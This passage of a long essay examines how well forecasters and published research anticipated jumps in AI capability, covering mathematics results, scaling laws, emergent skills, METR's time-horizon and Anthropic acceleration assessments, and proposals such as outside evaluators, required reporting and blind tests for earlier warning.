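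Other published results were discouraging. In October 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often did worse after reviewing their own reasoning without outside help. The finding was sound for existing models, but nobody had yet trained those models intensively to catch their own mistakes. Taking it as evidence against machine reasoning in general would have repeated the cloning sceptics' error of generalising from one method.

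Dated forecasts existed for a related goal, the MATH benchmark of competition problems. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2021, the best model scored about 7%. They extended the trend, estimated that a model would need around 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that progress would require new algorithms. That August, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt reported the predictions of professional forecasters he had commissioned, who expected 13% by June 2022 and about 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 50% in June 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that better methods were necessary, and one of these was having the model write out its steps, but hardly anyone expected the methods to come within 16 months.

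### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians had more notice than language researchers, and the results of 2026 still astonished them.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored 28 out of 42 points on the problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and it learned from the proofs that passed. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, with language models that wrote in ordinary English.

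It was unclear how much this implied for research. An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, whereas an open problem may need ideas that nobody has had. The writer Benjamin Todd expected a gap of this kind. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he admits that he had put the chance of AI solving a problem of Millennium Prize standard by December 2027 at 7%. (The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar reward.)

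The first signs from research were confusing because a false claim was followed within three months by a real result. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, some of which few people had ever tried. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but it had only found solutions already in the literature. In January 2026, AI systems solved Erdős problem 728 with little human help.

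Events then moved quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI model resolves Erdős's unit distance conjecture |
| June | At least one AI answers six or seven of ten research problems essentially correctly |
| September | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the flow of fluids |
| 6 October | OpenAI releases papers on 372 open problems |
| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude |

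The June test, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), was the best public sign that AI could do ordinary research mathematics. Mathematicians contributed problems that had come up in their own work. Scientific American reported the scores, but also that the models had produced a great deal of rubbish that people had to sort through. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) still described answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes, so a cautious reader could have thought that AI was good at only one kind of problem.

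The October release included the strongest precursor. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are spaced. It says that the relevant zeros all lie on the centre line of a strip, where one coordinate is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8, which ruled them out in a quarter of the strip. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. The mathematician Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result was "complete science fiction".

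The full proof followed 45 days later. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several Lean checkers within a day. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shown it to other mathematicians, who are still checking it. If it holds, there were two ways to prove the hypothesis, and hardly anyone outside a small group could have known about either.

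At least some of the methods were already public. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems both used a trick of his, along with two recent papers based on it. This fits well with Don Swanson's idea that the literature contains connections nobody has made. But Sauer, who knew the trick better than anyone, was "stunned" by the results it led to.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often were solved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

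Hardly any dated forecasts came close. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this standard. The expert panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the wave. Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

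Expectations lagged behind AI's progress even as the results arrived. On 22 September 2026 the mathematician Antonio Auffinger wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* (Auffinger, 2026) that nobody could predict where the field would be in three months. He was right to be uncertain, since the Riemann proof came two months later. After Navier–Stokes, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Williams also reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The 10% forecast could have been reasonable even though the event happened, but Tao's guess was off by 24 years.

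### The four questions

| | GPT-3 (early 2020) | Reasoning models (mid-2024) | Solved open problems (early 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the needed results and tools in print? | Yes | Nearly all | Only in part, as companies had not published their best methods |
| Had anyone stated the possibility? | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Had anyone given good reason to expect success soon? | For better text prediction, but not for the new abilities | Yes, where answers are easy to check | For lesser problems, but not for the most famous |
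| How strong were the reasons for doubt? | Moderate | Moderate to weak | Moderate |

The entries for reasoning models are the strongest evidence that recent jumps in AI were visible beforehand. An attentive insider in mid-2024 could have expected something like o1 within a year or two, but nobody had published an argument for how large the improvement would be.

### How the forecasters scored

The best comparison of superforecasters with subject experts comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 of them made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that later occurred.

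| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, though they too thought each outcome unlikely. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known AI safety researchers, also recorded odds of an Olympiad gold by the end of 2025, at about 8% and at least 16% respectively. The four misses count less against the forecasters than four independent failures would, because all four outcomes came from the same general improvement in language models.

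Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2030. Todd had predicted faster progress, with a score of 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

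Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts, published in October 2026, ranks the groups in much the same order. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress. In August 2025, Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

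Most of these forecasters expected AI to keep improving but underestimated how fast it would. Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow to about halfway between the new rate and the old one. He also read percentages too literally. When a score grows by a steady multiple, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it barely shows on a chart.

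### Forecasts that were too fast

Prominent people also predicted jumps in AI that did not come on time. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 bold predictions, five of which had come due by September. Only the prediction of an Olympiad gold was right. The four wrong predictions were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. Because the site selects bold claims, this result doesn't measure the accuracy of forecasters in general.

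Company leaders made several of those claims, and Todd finds that they were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. That error is large for a six-month forecast, but small compared with the error in a guess of 2054. Todd also reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that many readers thought extreme. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

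Some forecasts were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey from around the start of 2025 with the scores at the end of that year.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
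| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two predicted too little progress and one predicted too much. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and OpenAI announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, while the survey was open. The new model raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, so late respondents had already seen part of the jump.

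According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on total output or employment by now. The underestimates concern models' performance on tests and what people pay for the models, so they give little reason to move every AI forecast earlier.

### Papers or trend lines?

No study has compared forecasters who read the technical papers with those who did not, so experts have to stand in for readers. Experts beat superforecasters on AI, perhaps because they read the papers, but perhaps because they expect faster technological progress than other people do. That expectation would make their forecasts better when progress is fast but worse when it is slow, and in the same tournament they did worse than superforecasters on green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster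 expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50.

The survey with the 2054 median is stronger evidence against the idea that reading papers helps people foresee advances, because everyone who answered had published at a top AI conference. Writing papers in a field evidently does not ensure a good sense of how fast it is moving, perhaps because most researchers follow only their own specialty.

Simple extrapolation has a respectable record. Across all 38 tournament questions that had an answer by 2025, individual forecasters of both kinds and the groups' median forecasts did not beat a formula that extended the existing trend. Many of those questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a formula.

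ForecastBench tests AI systems against superforecasters on questions about future events. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extrapolated the trend had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports those earlier dates.

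A forecast of FrontierMath scores depends heavily on how one extrapolates the trend. Someone in January 2026 could have assumed that the gain of 2025 would repeat. The forecast would then have depended on whether they measured that gain from a starting score of 2% or from the 24% that o3 reached in December 2024, and on whether they expressed it in percentage points or as a multiple of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

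| Starting score | Forecast for the end of 2026, same gain in points | Forecast for the end of 2026, same multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% | 57% | 60% |

The best of these is very close to the 94% that models reached in September, but nobody could have known in January which to choose. All four are well above the 32% that Todd predicted, although he made his forecast five months earlier, when he didn't have the year-end score.

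Trend lines fail when the method changes, as Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of 10<sup>35</sup> parameters did, and this is when papers are most useful. In mid-2024, someone who had read about STaR, verifiers and longer thinking had a reason to distrust the old trend in mathematics, but could not have worked out how steep the new one would be until o1 and o3 were tested.

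## Which signs could reveal the next jump in AI capability?

Each kind of sign in the historical cases has a counterpart in AI, and researchers can measure most of these counterparts. Roslin's researchers could clone sheep only in the breeding season, but an AI laboratory can train the same language model design at a dozen sizes and see at which size a skill appears.

| Historical sign | AI counterpart | How researchers measure it | How well it has worked |
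|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained anomaly (Fermi's half-lives) | A model that scores far above the trend | Distance from the line through earlier models | Easy to see, but only once the model exists |
| Untested suggestion (Kleppe's paragraph) | A method tried only on small models | No standard measure | Pointed towards reasoning models, but gave no date |
| All components available (PCR by 1982) | Enough data and computing power for a known method | Scaling laws | Good for training loss, unreliable for skills |
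| Success in an easier version (lambs from embryo cells) | A skill that appears in a few attempts out of many, or after extra training | Pass@k and fine-tuning | Promising over short distances |
| Steep measured trend (protein contacts) | Rising test scores and task lengths | Extrapolation | Typical errors of 8 to 10 points, until the method changes |

### What scaling laws predict

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A scaling law relates this loss to the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here with simpler letters:

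L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became. Researchers estimate all five constants from small models and use the formula to predict the loss of a large one.

Suppose E is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and the second and third terms each equal 0.5 for a small model. Because 10<sup>0.3</sup> is about 2, multiplying the parameters by ten roughly halves the second term, and multiplying the data by ten roughly halves the third. Doing both takes 100 times as much computing power, because the computing power needed is proportional to N × D.

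| Parameters and data | Computing power | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 2.70 | 7% |
| 10× | 100× | 2.20 | 11% |
| 100× | 10,000× | 1.95 | 14% |

Estimating the constants takes care. Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no law. With 256 combinations they found an accurate law, though they warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

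There is evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even when nobody can name those capabilities in advance. A company can therefore forecast that its next model will be better without knowing what it will be able to do.

### Why skills can appear suddenly

Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing it is the accuracy per step raised to the twentieth power.

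| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A researcher who tracked only completed tasks would see almost nothing and then a jump, although accuracy per step had risen steadily.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if small models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some tests, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be a mirage caused by the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores that count only exact answers can jump while the probability a model gives to the right answer rises smoothly.

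Both sides can be right about the 20-step task. Anyone measuring single steps could have predicted the jump, as Schaeffer's argument implies. But a mathematician has no use for a proof with one false step, so the change from 12% to 82% is real for anyone who needs the whole task done. Schaeffer's argument is best read as a claim that the right measurement can make a jump visible in advance.

Someone still has to find that measurement. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that emergent skills are hard to predict because small models all seem to perform the same. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, rose before falling, varied erratically or showed no trend. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean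 trend in one team's models but rose and fell in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho add that changing the scoring removes some jumps but not all.

### Predictors and their errors

Giving a model many attempts can reveal a skill early. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that is right on 80% of steps completes a 20-step task only 1.2% of the time, but its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0115)<sup>100</sup>, or 69%.

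*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits curves for 1, 100 and 10,000 attempts at competition mathematics problems. The data come from Pythia, a family of public models, and cover about five orders of magnitude of computing power. The researchers then test the curves by predicting the largest model's results from those of models trained with less computing power.

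Rare successes matter more now than they did before reasoning models. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that reach the right answer, so if a model shows a skill once in 100 attempts, further training may make it reliable. Looking for these rare successes requires answers that a computer can check. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because 100 guesses among four options will almost certainly include the right one.

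Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of one task, can also reveal a skill early. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found that it made skills appear in smaller models than usual. By varying the number of examples, they could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have a skill without fine-tuning. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a doubling time of nine months for the computing power used in large training runs. At that rate, a fourfold increase would give about 18 months' notice, though a new training method could make it much shorter.

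In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models, rather than training their own, to estimate the score that 98% of models would not exceed at each amount of training computation. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models at or below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%.

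This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the boundary missed by 2.2 points on average across all six tests, while one that ignored computing power missed by only 3.6. Each later period also lasted just three months, and the check covered only amounts of computation that the earlier models had also used. The boundary failed most in competition mathematics, where new models repeatedly beat it. That failure could itself be a sign, because when many new models beat the boundary without using more computation, someone has probably found a better method.

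Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores. Predicting from computing power alone gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method, with an error of about 8 points, estimated a model's general ability from its release date and then its test score from that ability. A similar method, with an error of 9.5 points, produced forecasts for January 2026. These forecasts can now be compared with the scores that Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025.

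| Test | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The RE-Bench forecast assumed that nobody had tuned the software around the model, so it would inevitably be too low. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their method left out the gains from letting models think for longer. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey made similar errors on the first two tests and were almost exactly right on the third, so the method did no better than informed judgement.

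### Measuring progress in hours

METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, uses a different scale, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is an estimate of how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After a 2026 update, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would soon slow.

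Anthropic's Mythos Preview is an anomaly on this scale. The company announced it two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the new model's score on a general capability index into 2.86 further doublings, which gives a horizon of 87 hours. Any error in the index or the conversion would carry over into that figure.

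Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such numbers greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared them with the lengths of real research tasks that agents completed 80% of the time at OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated figure was 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, so forecasters can't correct the trend by dividing by a constant ratio.

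Either the tests have become less relevant or the internal figures understate progress, perhaps because staff give more capable agents harder work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### What papers no longer show

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on release dates because companies no longer disclose how much computation was used to train most leading models. Readers therefore lack the most important input to a scaling law.

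Nuclear physicists stopped publishing important results much more abruptly. Leo Szilard had been asking physicists since early 1939 not to publish results on chain reactions, and in 1940 American scientists and journal editors agreed to withhold papers on fission. One of the last important papers, published that June, announced the real element 93.

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov went to a university library to look for published responses to his discovery that uranium occasionally splits without being hit by a neutron. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

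Flerov was right, but his letter may not have been decisive, because Soviet spies had already sent reports from Britain. He could not tell from the silence how far the Americans had got, and their first chain reaction was still months away. Silence can also mean failure, as when Khorana's group stopped writing about repeated copying after 1974 because it had given up. Flerov's evidence was stronger because many rival groups had gone quiet at once, soon after an exciting discovery.

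His method would not work on AI companies, which have kept their best techniques secret for years, so one more secret would not stand out. They also have models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the acceleration is plain when the unreleased models are included.

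### METR inside Anthropic

An outside assessment made those unreleased scores public. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

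METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, an index that combines many tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

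The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

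Even so, the access seems to have changed minds. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Specialists who followed the public evidence closely had underestimated what the company's own data showed.

One strong public clue came from Anthropic, which reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because experiments may have to wait for available computers.

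Anthropic's own warnings were less clear. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found its staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and it asked for more leading indicators, which are measures that change before the capability arrives. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it "plausible" in the private version that the factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early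 warning threshold.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI chose to publish its own figures on how much its researchers use agents and what the agents produce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the most useful trend, the share of research tasks that agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
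|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. No outsider could have calculated this from papers or public tests. But OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself, and it could stop publishing them at any time.

### Four ways to get earlier warning

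| Remedy | What it would reveal | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with internal access | Unreleased models, internal trends and bottlenecks | Months of skilled work, and a risk of leaks | The company can redact evidence or refuse access |
| Required reporting | The same few figures from every company | Legal work and secure storage | Definitions go out of date, and companies can choose flattering measurements |
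| Dated forecasts by staff | What the people closest to the work expect | A few hours each quarter | Staff may have reasons to exaggerate or understate |
| Regular blind tests | Comparable results on new problems | Experts must keep writing problems | Companies may not enter their best models |

Dated forecasts are the easiest sign to produce, and at least one company already makes them. METR's description of what it had access to, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. A company could deposit such forecasts with a regulator and publish them after the model's release. Over a few years, outsiders would learn how much warning staff usually had of a jump in capability, without relying on anyone's memory.

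Blind tests modeled on CASP would measure what a model can do now, which a forecast does not show. The problems could come from mathematicians and engineers, who often have solutions they have not yet published, just as CASP's experimenters had unreleased protein structures. Independent assessors could run the same problems on every company's best model, released or not, and report rare successes as well as the usual score. CASP's two-year interval would be far too long, because if time horizons really grow tenfold a year, they would grow a hundredfold between contests.

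Both schemes work badly if companies can opt out, which is the main argument for required reporting. The requirement could be modest, such as each company's best internal score on agreed tests and the share of research tasks its agents complete. It would still miss anything nobody had thought to ask about. An evaluator inside the company can notice a surprise and follow it up, so access is worth its higher cost where the reported figures look odd. Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get around the redactions once but would not provide figures regularly.

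Anthropic's objection that disclosure helps rivals has some merit. Even an outline of AlphaFold 2's method helped David Baker's group close much of the gap with it. A test score helps rivals much less, and companies already publish scores when they release a model. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for methods and estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator or evaluator could read in confidence. The public would then have to trust that reader's judgement, as it now has to trust METR's.

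The other objection is that people ignore an alarm that goes off too often. Because breakthroughs are rare, even a fairly good sign of one is usually a false alarm, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how uncertain an estimate can be. An alarm set at 1.2 would go off under nearly every analysis of Anthropic's data, while whether one set at 2 went off would depend on who did the analysis. Publishing the estimate with its range, instead of only whether it has crossed a threshold, would avoid part of this problem.

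The response can also depend on the strength of the sign. A weak sign might lead only to more tests on the model, a stronger one to an outside evaluation, and only a confirmed jump to a delayed release. Whoever runs the warning system should also publish its false alarms, so that others can judge how seriously to take the next alarm.
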